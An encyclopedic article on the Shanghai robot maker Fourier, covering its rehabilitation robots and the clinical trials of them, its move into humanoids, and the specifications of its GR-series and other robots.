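# Fourier, the Shanghai humanoid robot maker that built the Max prototype with Meta

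## Fourier's origins in rehabilitation robots and its move to humanoids

Fourier (傅利叶, called Fourier Intelligence in English until 2024) is a private robotics company in Shanghai. It makes rehabilitation robots, which move or support a patient's limbs during therapy, for example after a stroke. It also makes humanoid robots, which have a head, a torso and two arms and usually stand on two legs. Gu Jie (Alex Gu in English) founded the company in 2015 and is its chief executive.

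Fourier became widely known at the end of October 2026, when the news site The Information reported that it and Meta had built a humanoid prototype called Max in about three months. Fourier did not confirm the report. It told the Global Times only that any updates would come through official channels (Liu and Tao, 2026, *Meta's reported humanoid robot tie-up with Fourier spotlights China-US robotics complementarity*).

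### Gu Jie and the founding of the company

Gu studied mechanical engineering at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In 2002, at about 21, he and a student team entered China's first national robot innovation contest, and their basketball-shooting robot won the prize for the most creative idea, according to a newspaper profile of the company (Ma, 2025, *让机器人成长为得力伙伴*). Zhou Bin, who later became a Fourier vice-president, was building robots in the same years as a student at Tsinghua University. After graduating in 2003, Gu joined National Instruments, an American maker of measurement equipment, where he worked on data collection and signal processing (CompassList, *Alex Gu (Gu Jie)*).

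The 2008 Wenchuan earthquake turned Gu towards medicine. In CompassList's late-2019 profile *Fourier Intelligence*, he recalled that hardly anyone in China had known what rehabilitation was before the earthquake, and that rehabilitation centres then opened all over the country. He spent time in hospitals watching therapists move patients' arms and thighs by hand. He began working on rehabilitation robots in 2009 and in 2012 founded Jinghe Robot, whose product was called Flexbot.

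Gu talked about this first venture in one of two July 2023 interviews that Chris reposted in English on a robot forum, under the title *Meet Alex Gu, Founder of Fourier, company behind the GR-3 Care-bot*. The early machine and its controller weighed hundreds of kilograms, so patients could not walk while wearing it. The team took on factory automation jobs to fund the work. The device maker QJ Rehab bought Jinghe in 2015.

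In July of that year Gu started Fourier in Zhangjiang, a technology district in the east of Shanghai, to build a device small enough to wear. He named the company after Joseph Fourier, the French mathematician whose methods break a complicated signal into simple waves. Gu had worked in signal processing, where engineers use those methods constantly.

Accounts differ on who else counts as a founder. CompassList's *Xu Zhenhua* names Xu, an engineer who had already set up Jinghe with Gu. Xu was Fourier's technology chief from 2015 to 2018, then left to start another exoskeleton company, ULS Robotics. Most articles instead name Zen Koh, a rehabilitation-technology executive in Singapore, who discusses his reasons for co-founding the company in *Building a better future for patients*. However, his reported start date casts doubt on whether he was a founder. EIN Presswire's *Top Rehabilitation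 Robotics Society, IISART, elected Fourier Intelligence Global CEO Zen Koh* (2020) calls Koh a co-founder but also says he joined in June 2018. A Fourier Intelligence release from February 2023 says the same.

Koh joined Fourier three years after it was founded, the year it opened its Singapore office, and became the head of its international business. The company seems to have given him the title "co-founder" later. By August 2025 another company, Robotimize (2025), was calling him its strategic adviser.

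### Exoskeletons and force control

Gu planned to build an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a patient wears to stand or walk. The Israeli firm ReWalk had won American approval for one in 2014, and he wanted a Chinese equivalent. Ma describes the early work through Yang Zhihao, the eleventh employee, who joined in 2016 and played the patient himself. Once, the steel frame clamped around him as soon as he had it on and tipped him onto the floor. Its centre of gravity was too high for a human gait. The hip joints also tended to stall when a heavier patient tried to rise from a chair. The team fitted stronger motors and used scrap paper and simple simulation software to work out the best angle for rising and the order in which the joints should push.

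Engineers call the unit that drives such a joint an actuator. An electric motor alone spins fast but with little turning force, so an actuator adds a reducer, a set of gears that trades speed for force. It also contains control electronics and a sensor that measures the joint's angle. In the knee of an exoskeleton, the actuator does the job of the thigh muscle that straightens the leg.

A rehabilitation robot needs force control, which means regulating how hard a joint pushes as well as where it goes. A typical factory arm moves to its programmed position with as much force as it needs, which can hurt a patient. Force control lets a robot work more like a therapist, who feels the resistance when bending a stroke patient's stiff elbow, eases off when the muscle tightens, and lets the patient do as much of the movement as they can. Gu has said his engineers concentrated on this skill in the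 early years, and in 2020 he told KrASIA, a news site that covers Asian start-ups, that Fourier was ahead of some foreign competitors in it.

Fourier built an arm robot first because it was easier than a leg robot. By the end of 2016 it had the M2, which could move a patient's arm through an exercise, assist a weak movement or resist a strong one. Gu also had a commercial reason to develop arm and leg robots side by side. One-sided paralysis affects both an arm and a leg, so he reckoned that any hospital buying a robot for one would want a robot for the other.

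The X1, a leg exoskeleton, followed in March 2017. Fourier describes it as the first of its type for commercial use in mainland China. Sensors at each joint and under the soles measured pressure, and the machine adjusted the wearer's stride in response, according to China Daily's *Zhangjiang companies make a noise at World AI Conference* (2018). It could not balance by itself, and its wearers needed crutches.

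Its successor, the X2, came out in January 2019 and weighed 18 kilograms. When the control system detects that the wearer's upper body is tilting, motors at the hips and knees move the legs. KrASIA reported on one user, Yao Fang, who lost the ability to walk in a car accident in 1998 and won a gold medal in wheelchair fencing at the 2012 Paralympics. With the X2, she could leave her wheelchair for a while to visit a park or a supermarket, though she still used forearm crutches.

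### The price problem, EXOPS, RHK and RehabHub

Fourier sold the X2 partly on price. CompassList gave a range of 300,000 to 600,000 yuan, compared with more than 3 million yuan in China for the Lokomat, a large Swiss installation that holds the patient over a treadmill. ReWalk's wearable frame is a closer match to the X2, and the price gap is much smaller. KrASIA listed the ReWalk at $69,500 to $85,000, against roughly $42,000 to $70,000 for the standard X2. Gu attributed the saving to designing the expensive parts in-house and to cheap Chinese supply chains, including the company's own factory in Kunshan, near Shanghai.

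Fourier also sold to university laboratories. In January 2019 it launched EXOPS, the Exoskeleton & Robotics Open Platform System, with National Instruments and the University of Melbourne. The platform opened the X2's software and modular hardware to outside programmers, so laboratories could test new ways of controlling an exoskeleton without building one first. A team at Xi'an Jiaotong University used it to connect a brain-computer interface to the X2, which then walked when it detected from the wearer's brain signals that they intended to walk. A year later a laboratory at ETH Zurich agreed to test and improve the platform (Fourier Intelligence, 2020). The open version of the X2 started at about 800,000 yuan, more than the hospital version. Fourier would later return to this model of selling hardware for other people to program.

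Ordinary hospitals were harder to sell to, because even 300,000 yuan is a lot for a small public hospital and many had nobody trained to use such a machine. In June 2020 Fourier agreed to buy Zhuhai RHK Healthcare, a three-year-old firm that built rehabilitation departments for hospitals and trained their staff. KrASIA reported the price as "tens of millions" of yuan, a large sum for a company that had raised nearly 100 million yuan in its two latest funding rounds combined. RHK had 200 hospital clients and also arranged leasing and finance for hospitals that could not pay for a robot outright.

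Gu said the purchase would get Fourier's technology into "grassroots-level hospitals in a standardized format". Ma writes that by 2025 the company's exoskeletons had reached most of Shanghai's community health centres, and its equipment had reached clinics around Yumen, in the remote north-west. It is impossible to tell how much of that came from RHK.

Fourier introduced RehabHub around the turn of 2020 as part of the same change of strategy. According to VBData, the company was then moving from making equipment to supplying whole rehabilitation departments. RehabHub is a family of machines for arms, wrists, ankles, legs and balance, plus the network that connects them. In fineeng.eu's 2025 interview *FOURIER REHAB, INDUSTRY-LEADING GENERAL PURPOSEROBOTICS*, the sales executive Owen Teoh said therapists can use the network to follow each patient's measurements and adjust the exercises, on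 site or remotely. IFR's *Implementing Intelligent Robotics in Geriatric Rehabilitation* describes one installation, in a Singapore nursing home that was struggling to give a growing number of elderly patients enough therapy.

Fourier promoted its rehabilitation robots as a way to save labour. China was short of as many as 300,000 physiotherapists, according to CompassList, and Teoh said in 2019 that one therapist could supervise three patients on Fourier's machines. By 2023 Gu claimed that two therapists and 32 robots could get 120 patients through their training. These ratios come from the company selling the robots. Niu Chuanxin, who runs a rehabilitation research laboratory at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, made the more modest claim to KrASIA that one therapist can look after a group if each patient has a robot. Whether the patients recover better is a separate question for clinical trials.

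Fourier's customer numbers also need some care. CompassList counted more than 500 hospitals and centres in late 2019, and in July 2023 the company claimed more than 2,000 institutions in over 40 countries. The Robot Report's *Fourier Intelligence rebrands to Fourier and Fourier Rehab* (2024) and UPOV's *Designing the Human–Robot Relationship*, a company profile written after August 2025, both give the same figures as the 2023 claim. Fourier says it is growing, so a count that has stayed the same for two years is probably a marketing claim that it no longer updates.

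### Why a maker of hospital machines built a humanoid

Gu had wanted to build a humanoid since his student days. Fourier's engineers debated the idea in 2016, when the company was a year old, and dropped it because the technology was not ready and nobody would have bought one. They returned to it in June 2019. By then the rehabilitation business was selling to hundreds of hospitals and could support a second project. Fourier also had little competition. The United States had a handful of two-legged machines, such as Boston Dynamics' Atlas and Agility Robotics' Digit, and most Chinese firms were making four-legged robots, which are easier to build.

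The project was secret even inside the company. It was meant to build up technology for the long term, and Gu did not want somebody else to do it first. He said he "did not consider the business purpose too much", according to the translation Chris posted.

He also had a technical argument. "Humanoid robots require very good motors that are both powerful and light", he told the South China Morning Post (2023), and Fourier could make such motors because its rehabilitation machines needed them too. A robot's legs have to carry the weight of their own motors. If the knee motor gets heavier, the hip motor has to get stronger to swing the leg, which usually makes it heavier as well. An exoskeleton has the same problem, and some of the extra weight falls on a patient who can barely stand. Both machines therefore need actuators that deliver a lot of turning force for their weight.

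The chronology supports him. The X1 used actuators bought from other companies, and their motors, drive boards and reducers took up room. In 2018, while working on the X2, Fourier started designing its own actuator, codenamed FSA, which combined these parts in a single unit. The humanoid project began a year later, so the company did have a head start on the component that mattered most. Ma likewise treats the integrated actuator as the link between the exoskeletons and the GR-1, the humanoid that Fourier launched in 2023.

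A humanoid needs many more actuators than an exoskeleton, though, and in more sizes. Engineers count them by degrees of freedom, the independent ways a robot can move. An elbow that only bends and straightens has one, while a shoulder has three because the arm can swing forwards, lift sideways and twist. The X2 has motors only at the hips and knees, but the GR-1 has 40 degrees of freedom over its whole body. Gu acknowledged that one actuator design was not enough and that Fourier had to develop a range for the humanoid.

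Gu's argument is weaker on control. He likes to say that a leg exoskeleton is already a two-legged humanoid, but an exoskeleton has a person inside it who decides where to go and uses crutches to prevent a fall. A humanoid has to do both by itself, and walking is hard to control because every step involves losing and recovering balance. Fourier had not solved self-balancing for the X1. According to Ma, the exoskeletons had used force feedback, whereas the humanoid's control software came to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and on methods that predict the robot's motion. It seems that the actuators, sensors and suppliers carried over from the hospital machines, but that much of the balance control required new work. Gu described the move to humanoids as a natural evolution in the summer of 2023, when he had a humanoid to launch.

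### The walking prototype of 2022

Fourier had a two-legged prototype in 2020, according to its own timeline. The breakthrough came in 2022, three years into the project, when a 1.65-metre robot stood up and walked without a tether. Fourier held back the footage until 13 June 2023, when it announced that it would release a humanoid the following month. The video showed the robot walking and was date-stamped July 2022.

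Many viewers were impressed, and some outside China said the video was computer-generated. Gu took this calmly, telling the South China Morning Post that the field was young and that twenty years earlier people had argued about whether electric cars could ever travel on roads.

Fourier showed the GR-1 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2023, and the newspaper's reporter, who visited the company's laboratory that month, found engineers refining and testing it. The robot was real, but viewers can't tell much from a short promotional film about how often it fell over between takes. Gu put its walking and obstacle-crossing at 20 to 30% of what he was hoping for.

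Gu also said that Fourier would make the robot's "body" and leave the "brain" to AI developers. If someone asks a robot to fetch a cup from the next room, the brain is the software that interprets the request, recognises the cup and splits the job into steps. The body is the legs, arms, hands, cameras and battery that carry out those steps. Control software between the two keeps the robot upright as it walks. Gu compared this software to the cerebellum, the part of the human brain that coordinates movement, and counted it as Fourier's job.

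This repeated the EXOPS model, with a humanoid in place of the exoskeleton. The intended buyers were AI companies and research teams. Zhou said some AI companies had bought prototypes before the design was final so they could test their own programs on them. Fourier's engineers also experimented by connecting ChatGPT to the upper half of a humanoid, which then performed an Arabic-style dance.

By July 2023 about 70% of the company's resources were going into humanoids, according to Gu. He expected them to bring in more revenue than the rehabilitation robots within three to five years.

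### Xi Jinping's visit, the new name and the two businesses

Chinese officials had noticed Fourier well before it had a humanoid. In August 2019, Xin Guobin, a vice-minister of industry, cited it as a model for medical robotics in a speech at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. A much more prominent endorsement came on 28 November 2023, when President Xi Jinping toured an exhibition of Shanghai's science and technology. Xinhua's *Xi inspects exhibition on Shanghai's sci-tech innovations in Shanghai* (2023) lists Gu among the people its crew interviewed about the tour, and The Standard's *Chinese robot developers hope for road out of uncanny valley* says Xi met the company's leaders. Xi reportedly asked whether people could talk to the robot and have it do simple tasks.

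The Wire China places the meeting at Fourier's headquarters, probably by mistake. The exhibition was in Zhangjiang Science City, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce's *Xi stresses Shanghai's key intl role* (2023), and Zhangjiang is also where Gu set up the company.

The company shortened its name to Fourier in July 2024, and its rehabilitation business became Fourier Rehab at the same time. The company's own timeline lists the change under 2023, but The Robot Report covered it as news on 16 July 2024, and Teoh's interview also gives 2024.

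Fourier remained one company after this change, although some descriptions suggest that it split in two. The Robot Report, working from the company's announcement, calls Fourier Rehab a specialised subsidiary within the Fourier group. Exoskeleton Report's trade directory entry, *Fourier Rehabilitation*, describes two divisions of one company. Neither mentions separate owners, and customers can still buy rehabilitation machines and humanoids together. *Fourier's Humanoid Robots, Other Smart Devices Get to Work* (Hu, June 2026) reports that a single Fourier contract covered both the RehabHub machines and the humanoids at a new rehabilitation centre run by Malaysia's social security agency.

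## Clinical studies of Fourier's rehabilitation robots

The best evidence on whether Fourier's machines help patients comes from three randomised trials of its arm robots, all in Chinese hospitals. The trials enrolled 196 stroke patients, of whom 113 were assigned to train on a robot. In two of the trials, patients who did some of their therapy on the robot regained more arm movement than patients who had only ordinary therapy. The third trial is the largest and most recent, but its published figures are inconsistent. There is much less evidence on the leg exoskeletons.

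### How an arm robot works in a session

The M2 moves a handle in a flat plane. The patient sits in front of it with the weak hand strapped to the handle and watches a screen. When a picture of a fruit or vegetable appears, they steer the handle to it, hold still for a second to collect it, and move on to the next. At Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, which ran one of the trials, patients did this about 100 to 180 times in half an hour.

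The machines have sensors that measure the hand's position and how hard the patient is pushing, according to a catalogue from Fourier Rehab (2024). In passive mode, the robot moves the hand to the target at a set speed and cancels out any push from the patient, but it stops if the push exceeds 80 newtons, roughly the weight of eight kilograms. In assistive mode it helps move the hand, and in resistive mode it pushes back.

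Patients relearn a movement by attempting it, so a robot that does all the work leaves them little to practise. The Ruijin therapists therefore set the force for each patient before every session. They began with 32 newtons of assistance, usually enough to complete the movement with no effort from the patient, and reduced it one newton at a time until the patient could barely complete the movement. For stronger patients, they added resistance one newton at a time. Fourier's product page for a later version, *ArmMotus™ M2 Pro*, calls this kind of help "assist-as-needed". The M2 in the trial could not give less than 15 newtons of help or more than 5 newtons of resistance, so some of the stronger patients may have found it too easy.

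The newer ArmMotus EMU works in three dimensions and can support part of the arm's weight, so a patient who cannot lift the arm can practise reaching upwards.

### Two trials of the M2

All three trials measured recovery with the Fugl-Meyer score for the arm. An examiner scores 33 items, including reflexes, bending the elbow and gripping, at 0, 1 or 2 points each, for a maximum of 66. The Ruijin researchers treated 5.25 points as the smallest gain that makes a real difference to a patient.

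A trial published in 2024 enrolled 53 people who had had a first stroke between one and twelve months earlier. One group had 30 minutes a day on Fourier's M2 robot and the other had 30 minutes a day of arm therapy from an occupational therapist, five days a week for four weeks. Everyone also had about two and a half hours of routine therapy a day. The examiners did not know who was in which group.

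Of the 48 patients who finished, those on the robot gained 7.9 points on average and the others gained 4.8. In the main analysis, the robot group improved 0.78 points a week faster, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.2. Patients therefore improved more on this scale with the robot than with the same amount of ordinary therapy. The effect is surprisingly large, given that the two groups' treatment differed for only about a sixth of their daily therapy time. Small trials often exaggerate effects, and the researchers called theirs a pilot.

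The benefit was also narrow, appearing in the shoulder and elbow but not clearly in the hand, which makes sense because the hand was strapped to the handle. The groups did not differ significantly on the Modified Barthel Index, a 100-point scale of everyday tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. Fifteen of the 24 patients in the robot group passed the 5.25-point threshold, against 11 of 24 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

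The researchers suggested that moderately impaired patients benefited most, because only that subgroup showed a significant difference. This argument is weak because the gap between robot and ordinary therapy was slightly bigger among the least impaired patients, but there were too few of them for it to reach significance. Public grants paid for the study, and the researchers declared no commercial ties.

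*The Fourier M2 robotic machine combined with occupational therapy* (Chinembiri, Ming and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier trial at Xuzhou Rehabilitation Hospital, with 25 patients in each of two groups. Five days a week for six weeks, one group had two daily sessions of occupational therapy, while the other had one session of therapy and one on the M2. The robot group regained more arm function. The researchers concluded that the robot might help to rebuild basic arm movements, but that this did not lead to full independence or a better quality of life.

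This trial is less reliable than the Ruijin one. PEDro, a database that rates physiotherapy trials, gives it 5 out of 10. It lost two points for not blinding patients and therapists, which is hardly possible when the treatment is a robot. It lost the other three for more serious flaws: the staff who enrolled patients could have known which group came next, the groups were not comparable at the start, and the analysis did not keep every patient in their assigned group.

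The researchers also kept changing the trial's plan, according to its ISRCTN registry entry, *Comparing the effects of Fourier M2 robotic rehabilitation machine* (2018). They first meant to tape patients' shoulders as well, but dropped the tape. They narrowed the age range from 30–90 to 45–75 and, in May 2019, widened the range of impairment they would accept. The hospital sponsored the trial, with money from provincial and city funds for young medical researchers.

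### The EMU trial and its conflicting numbers

The largest trial of a Fourier robot tested the EMU at Shanghai Seventh People's Hospital. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of body weight-supported Tai Chi Yunshou training*, divided 93 patients, all within six months of a first stroke, into three equal groups. Every patient had an hour of therapy a day, five days a week for 12 weeks. One group had only ordinary therapy. The second spent half of each hour playing games on the EMU, such as fishing and table tennis. The third spent that half-hour doing a tai chi exercise called Yunshou ("cloud hands"), while the EMU guided the weak arm in circles and gradually supported less of its weight.

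The Fugl-Meyer results for the 90 patients who finished were as follows. The last two columns should match.

| Daily hour of therapy | Score before | Score after 12 weeks | Gain, by subtraction | Gain, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary therapy only | 25.1 | 40.7 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Half ordinary, half robot games | 27.7 | 48.9 | 21.2 | 17.3 |
| Half ordinary, half robot-guided tai chi | 25.3 | 52.5 | 27.2 | 27.2 |

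The discrepancy affects the conclusion. If the robot-games group gained 21.2 points, it improved by over 5 points more than the ordinary-therapy group. If it gained 17.3, the difference was under 2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 6, and the games may have added nothing. Zhang and colleagues report a 7.4-point advantage for the robot at the end, which matches neither the scores nor the gains in their tables.

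The tai chi result is more solid. That group finished about 12 points ahead of ordinary therapy, with an interval of roughly 7 to 17. No group did tai chi without the robot, so it's hard to say how much of the benefit came from the robot rather than the exercise. If the lower figure for the games group is right, the exercise probably mattered more than the robot.

Both robot groups also gained more than the ordinary-therapy group on the everyday-tasks scale, though the overall difference among the three groups was not statistically significant. Other limits were that the trial took place in a single hospital, the patients and therapists knew which treatment each patient received, and the researchers registered the trial retrospectively.

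*Robotic task specific training for upper limb neurorehabilitation* (2024), a Melbourne study by Vincent Crocher and colleagues, examined how much practice patients could get through when therapists used a robot as they judged best. A therapist moved the robot's arm through a task, such as bringing a water bottle to the mouth, and the robot then helped the patient repeat it with the real object. *Training the Brain with A Robotic Arm*, a summary on the trade site MedicalSearch, identifies the robot as the EMU and reports an average of 218 movements per session, compared with about 32 in standard therapy.

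That is much more practice, but the study had no control group and was not designed to show whether patients recovered better. Crocher had also led the EMU's development. The University of Melbourne designed the machine with Fourier and the Royal Melbourne Hospital, then licensed the device and its patent to Fourier, according to the university's *EMU robot arms up stroke patients for rehabilitation* (2022).

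### Larger trials of other robots

Trials of other companies' arm robots are a reason not to expect too much from Fourier's. The largest, *Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke (RATULS)*, enrolled 770 patients at four British centres and published its results in 2019. Patients in the robot group trained on the MIT-Manus, an American robot, for 45 minutes three times a week over 12 weeks. The robot did not improve arm function significantly more than usual care or the same amount of intensive therapy from a person.

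*Comparative effectiveness of robot-assisted training versus enhanced upper extremity therapy* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for 172 patients in China, using a robot from Shanghai Electric GeniKIT. After three weeks, the robot group was ahead by 1.6 Fugl-Meyer points, with a 95% interval of −0.25 to 3.5. The robot was no worse than the same hours of ordinary therapy, but the trial did not show that it was better. One author worked for the manufacturer.

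Reviews that pool many small trials tend to be more favourable. *Robot-Assisted Therapy for Upper Limb Rehabilitation After Stroke*, a 2026 overview of such reviews, includes one that combined 46 studies with 2,533 patients and found immediate benefits for arm control and everyday function. Fourier's robots could be better than the MIT-Manus, or the difference could come from Ruijin's way of matching the force to each patient. Only a larger trial in several hospitals could settle that. For now, an hour on one of Fourier's arm robots most likely does about as much good as an hour with a therapist, and perhaps somewhat more for the shoulder and elbow.

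A robot that is only as good as a therapist could still be worth buying if it saves as much labour as Fourier claims, but these trials did not test one therapist supervising several patients.

Some descriptions of the evidence are much more generous. *Synergy-based functional electrical stimulation and robotic-assisted for retraining reach-to-grasp in stroke*, a 2023 plan for a trial combining a Fourier arm robot with electrical muscle stimulation, says the robot has been successfully tested on over 500 stroke patients and that about 100 of the robots are in use worldwide. The first figure is several times the number of robot patients in the three trials above, and the second is hard to reconcile with Fourier's claim of more than 500 client hospitals and centres in 2019. The passage may describe an older robot from another company.

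### Leg exoskeletons and approvals

Fourier became known for the X2, but there is little evidence on whether it helps people regain the ability to walk. Flinders University in Australia signed an agreement with Fourier to fit the X2 with the university's own sensor and controller before stroke trials in Adelaide. An Australian public research fund backed the three-year project, described in its title as a study of "feasibility and potential". The project does not seem to have produced published results on patients' recovery.

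There is also little information on medical approvals. In June 2022 the University of Melbourne expected the EMU to go on sale first in China, and said that approvals in the United States and Europe were still being sought. Approval would not show that a robot works better than ordinary therapy. It would also cover only the approved device and its stated uses, so Fourier could not rely on it for a humanoid.

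### Does experience with patients make a humanoid safe?

Fourier's rehabilitation robots have a good safety record in two trials that used them to move stroke patients' arms, but this doesn't establish that the company can be trusted to build a humanoid that works among people. Neither the Ruijin nor the Seventh People's Hospital researchers reported any harm from the robots, and 83 robot patients completed the trials. With no injuries among 83 people, the true injury rate could still be as high as about one in 28. Both trials also excluded people with serious cognitive or visual problems, who would find it hardest to keep out of a humanoid's way.

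Some of Fourier's experience with rehabilitation robots carries over to humanoids. The force control and actuators it developed for patients should reduce the harm when a humanoid's arm bumps into somebody. Fourier also knows how hospitals buy equipment and train staff to use it, which should help the company place humanoids there and learn from what goes wrong.

However, the hospital robots are safe largely for other reasons. The M2 touches the patient at one known point, the handle, and its fastest setting in the Ruijin trial was 12.5 centimetres a second. If it meets too much force, it can stop, leaving the patient sitting at a table. A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power to protect someone can make it fall on them. If a robot as tall as Fourier's 1.65-metre prototype toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second,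 more than 50 times the M2's top speed in the trial.

Even the exoskeletons gave Fourier little practice at preventing falls, because their users rely on crutches or, with the later *ExoMotus™ M4*, a support frame. A humanoid on a wide wheeled base would be much less likely to fall, but it could still hit somebody with an elbow or trap their fingers.

The other big difference is that a therapist supervised each robot session in the Ruijin trial. Before the robot started, staff chose the mode and measured how far the patient could reach. A humanoid working alone has to detect when someone is in pain, has lost their balance or is about to grab its arm. Fourier's clinical trials did not test any of this. To show that its humanoids are safe, the company would need to publish how often they fall, how hard they hit people when something goes wrong, and how they behave around frail people when nobody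 is supervising.

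## The humanoid models and their published specifications

Fourier publishes detailed specifications for its humanoids, including their weight, joint strength and battery life, but no figures for falls or injuries. The company launched three generations of full-size walking robot, the GR-1, GR-2 and GR-3, between 2023 and 2025. Over those generations, battery life tripled and the hands became much more capable, but the rated load for one arm stayed at 3 kilograms. Fourier also released the N1, a smaller robot with open-source designs, and in July 2026 it showed a desktop companion and a two-armed robot on wheels.

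### The GR-1, GR-2 and GR-3

At its launch in July 2023, the GR-1 stood 1.65 metres tall, weighed 55 kilograms and could walk at 5 kilometres an hour, according to JW Insights' *China tech startup Fourier Intelligence launches humanoid robot at Shanghai AI event*. *Fourier Intelligence launches production version of GR-1 humanoid robot* (Oitzman, 2023) lists 40 degrees of freedom and a peak hip torque, or turning force, of 300 newton-metres, but a later brochure from Fourier (2025) gives up to 44 degrees of freedom and 230 newton-metres. The brochure covers four versions, which differ in casing and in whether they have fingers or simple grippers.

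The GR-1's big weakness was its battery, which sits inside the robot's back. Fourier's *About GR-1*, the robot's manual, gives a battery life of about an hour, or 45 minutes of walking, and a charging time of five and a quarter hours. If the GR-1 walked until its battery ran out and then recharged, it could walk for only about three hours a day, which is manageable in a laboratory but not at a hotel reception.

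The GR-2 followed in September 2024. It is 10 centimetres taller and 8 kilograms heavier than the GR-1. In its launch statement, Fourier (2024) listed a detachable battery with twice the capacity, cables hidden inside the body, new hands and simpler joints. In the GR-1's ankle, two motors work together through linkages to tilt the foot, while the GR-2 has one motor for each direction of movement. Fourier said this made the robot cheaper to build and easier to debug, and made programs easier to transfer from a simulator to the real machine.

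The GR-2 has up to 53 degrees of freedom, compared with 44 for the GR-1, but only with optional hands that have 12 each. With the standard hands, which have six each, it has 41. Excluding the hands, the count fell from 32 in the GR-1 to 29 in the GR-2, because the GR-2 has a simpler waist and neck.

Fourier launched the GR-3 in August 2025 as a "Care-bot", a companion for places such as nursing homes and rehabilitation centres (TechNode, *Fourier Intelligence unveils the Care-bot GR-3, its first full-sized companion humanoid robot*, 2025). It returns to a height of 1.65 metres and has a soft covering, a more flexible waist and a system for responding to voices, faces and touch. Fourier's brochure, *A Caring and Capable Companion* (2025), describes its structure as "lighter, more compact", but at 71 kilograms the GR-3 is the heaviest of the three.

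The brochure also covers the GR-3C, a variant with a hard white shell instead of the soft covering and a ring-shaped display instead of the cat-like face. Fourier suggests it for research, dangerous jobs and rehabilitation training. Both versions have a 3-kilogram limit per arm, which is enough to hand somebody a large bottle of water but far too little to lift a patient out of bed.

### The open-source N1

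The N1 came out on 11 April 2025, between the GR-2 and the GR-3. It is about as tall as a seven-year-old child and has 23 degrees of freedom. Cai Yusheng, Fourier's research and development director, said it was for "grassroots innovators", whereas the GRx series was for business customers (Qiao (2025), in *Chinese Robotics Pioneer Fourier Unveils First Open-Source Android*).

Fourier released the N1's bill of materials, design drawings, assembly guide and basic operating software, according to the industry site CNMRA. Gu said the aim was to let people build humanoids without starting from scratch. zhangxinyue (2025) reported in TMTPost that developers could copy or modify the robot at almost "zero cost". That can only refer to the design, because anyone building an N1 still has to buy 23 actuators, a computer and a battery.

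The actuators are the main limit on how open the N1 is. According to Sacra's market-research note *Fourier's asymmetric open-source strategy*, Fourier shares materials including control software, simulation files and training code, but keeps its actuator designs and the core GR platform closed. A university can therefore study and reprogram the whole robot, but to build one it would have to buy Fourier's actuators or redesign the joints around someone else's. EXOPS, Fourier's earlier platform for exoskeleton research, had a similar arrangement.

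It is unclear what licence covers the N1 files. An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work, including for profit. Publishing files online does not by itself grant those rights, so a company that wants to sell robots based on the N1 would need to check the terms for both the drawings and the code.

The N1's published figures are also inconsistent. The launch reports gave a height of 1.3 metres, a peak torque of 96 newton-metres and a top speed of 3.5 metres a second. A specification sheet that Fourier Intelligence issued a month later lists 1.245 metres, 144 newton-metres and a running speed of 3 metres a second. Fourier may have changed the joints after the launch, or the reports may have used figures from a prototype.

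### The GR Nano and the GRW

Fourier showed two very different new robots at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. One, the GR Nano, is a small companion with large eyes, meant for a desk or bedside table, according to 快科技's *桌面猫猫头机器人GR Nano亮相* (2026). It reacts to touch, and its owner can shape its personality. Despite its name, it is more like an electronic pet than the full-size GR robots. It seems to have developed from a doll-sized prototype that Fourier took to the CES technology show in Las Vegas that January, which Gasgoo's *CES 2026* (2026) described as still in early development. The same family includes the GR Mini, a robot for exhibition halls, performances and elderly care.

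The GRW is built for heavier work, with two arms on a wheeled base. It weighs about 160 kilograms and can handle up to 16 kilograms, according to *Wheeled Dual-arm Robot Adapts to Diverse Tasks* (Du and Li, 2026). Its hands can reach from the floor to 2 metres high, and it is narrow enough to fit through an ordinary doorway. Users can swap its arms and attach different tools for jobs such as sorting parcels, loading machines or helping with rehabilitation exercises.

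The GRW has wheels, so it avoids a walking robot's problems with weight and balance. It needs fairly flat floors, but that is less of a problem in the warehouses, factories and care homes where Fourier hopes to sell it.

### Specifications and prices

The figures below come mainly from Fourier's manuals and brochures, but those for the GRW come from launch reports. The table leaves out the GR Nano because it is not a full humanoid. A dash means those sources give no figure.

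| | GR-1 | GR-2 | N1 | GR-3 and GR-3C | GRW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | July 2023 | September 2024 | April 2025 | August 2025 (GR-3) | July 2026 |
| Height | 1.65 m | 1.75 m | 1.25 m | 1.64 m | 1.16–1.65 m, adjustable |
| Weight | 52–60 kg | 63 kg | 39 kg | 71 kg | 160 kg |
| Degrees of freedom without hands | 32 | 29 | 23 | 31 | 29 |
| Degrees of freedom per hand | 6, or a gripper | 6, or 12 as an option | — | 6, or 12 as an option | Interchangeable tools |
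| Rated load | 3 kg per hand | 3 kg per arm | — | 3 kg per arm | 16 kg |
| Battery life | 1 h (45 min walking) | 2 h | 2 h | 3 h | Up to 4 h |
| Main processor | Intel i7 | Intel i7 | Intel i7 | AMD Ryzen 7 | — |
| Price | None announced at launch | — | Undecided at launch | Unofficial listing: $80,000 | — |
| Intended use | Research, reception, exhibitions | Research, reception, factories, rehabilitation | Independent developers | Companionship, care, research | Warehouses, factories, care |

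Fourier does not seem to publish list prices for its humanoids. RBTX's *Fourier GR1*, a parts marketplace listing, offers the GR-1 with delivery in about three weeks, but customers have to ask for a quote. The $80,000 price for the GR-3 comes from an independent directory, Humanoid.Guide's *GR-3*, which marks its entry "Not Verified". The entry also gives the robot's strength as 15 kilograms, five times Fourier's figure for one arm, so the price may be wrong too. The price is still plausible, since TMTPost's *China Unveils First Open-Source Humanoid Robot Fourier N1* put the cost of a typical humanoid at about 700,000 yuan, or nearly $100,000.

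### Actuators and hands

The GR-2 uses seven types of Fourier's own actuator, the FSA (Fourier Smart Actuator). Fourier's manual, *About GR-2*, lists a torque limit for every joint. The limits take seven different values, from 17 newton-metres in the neck and wrists to 366 in the knees and in the hip joints that swing the legs forward.

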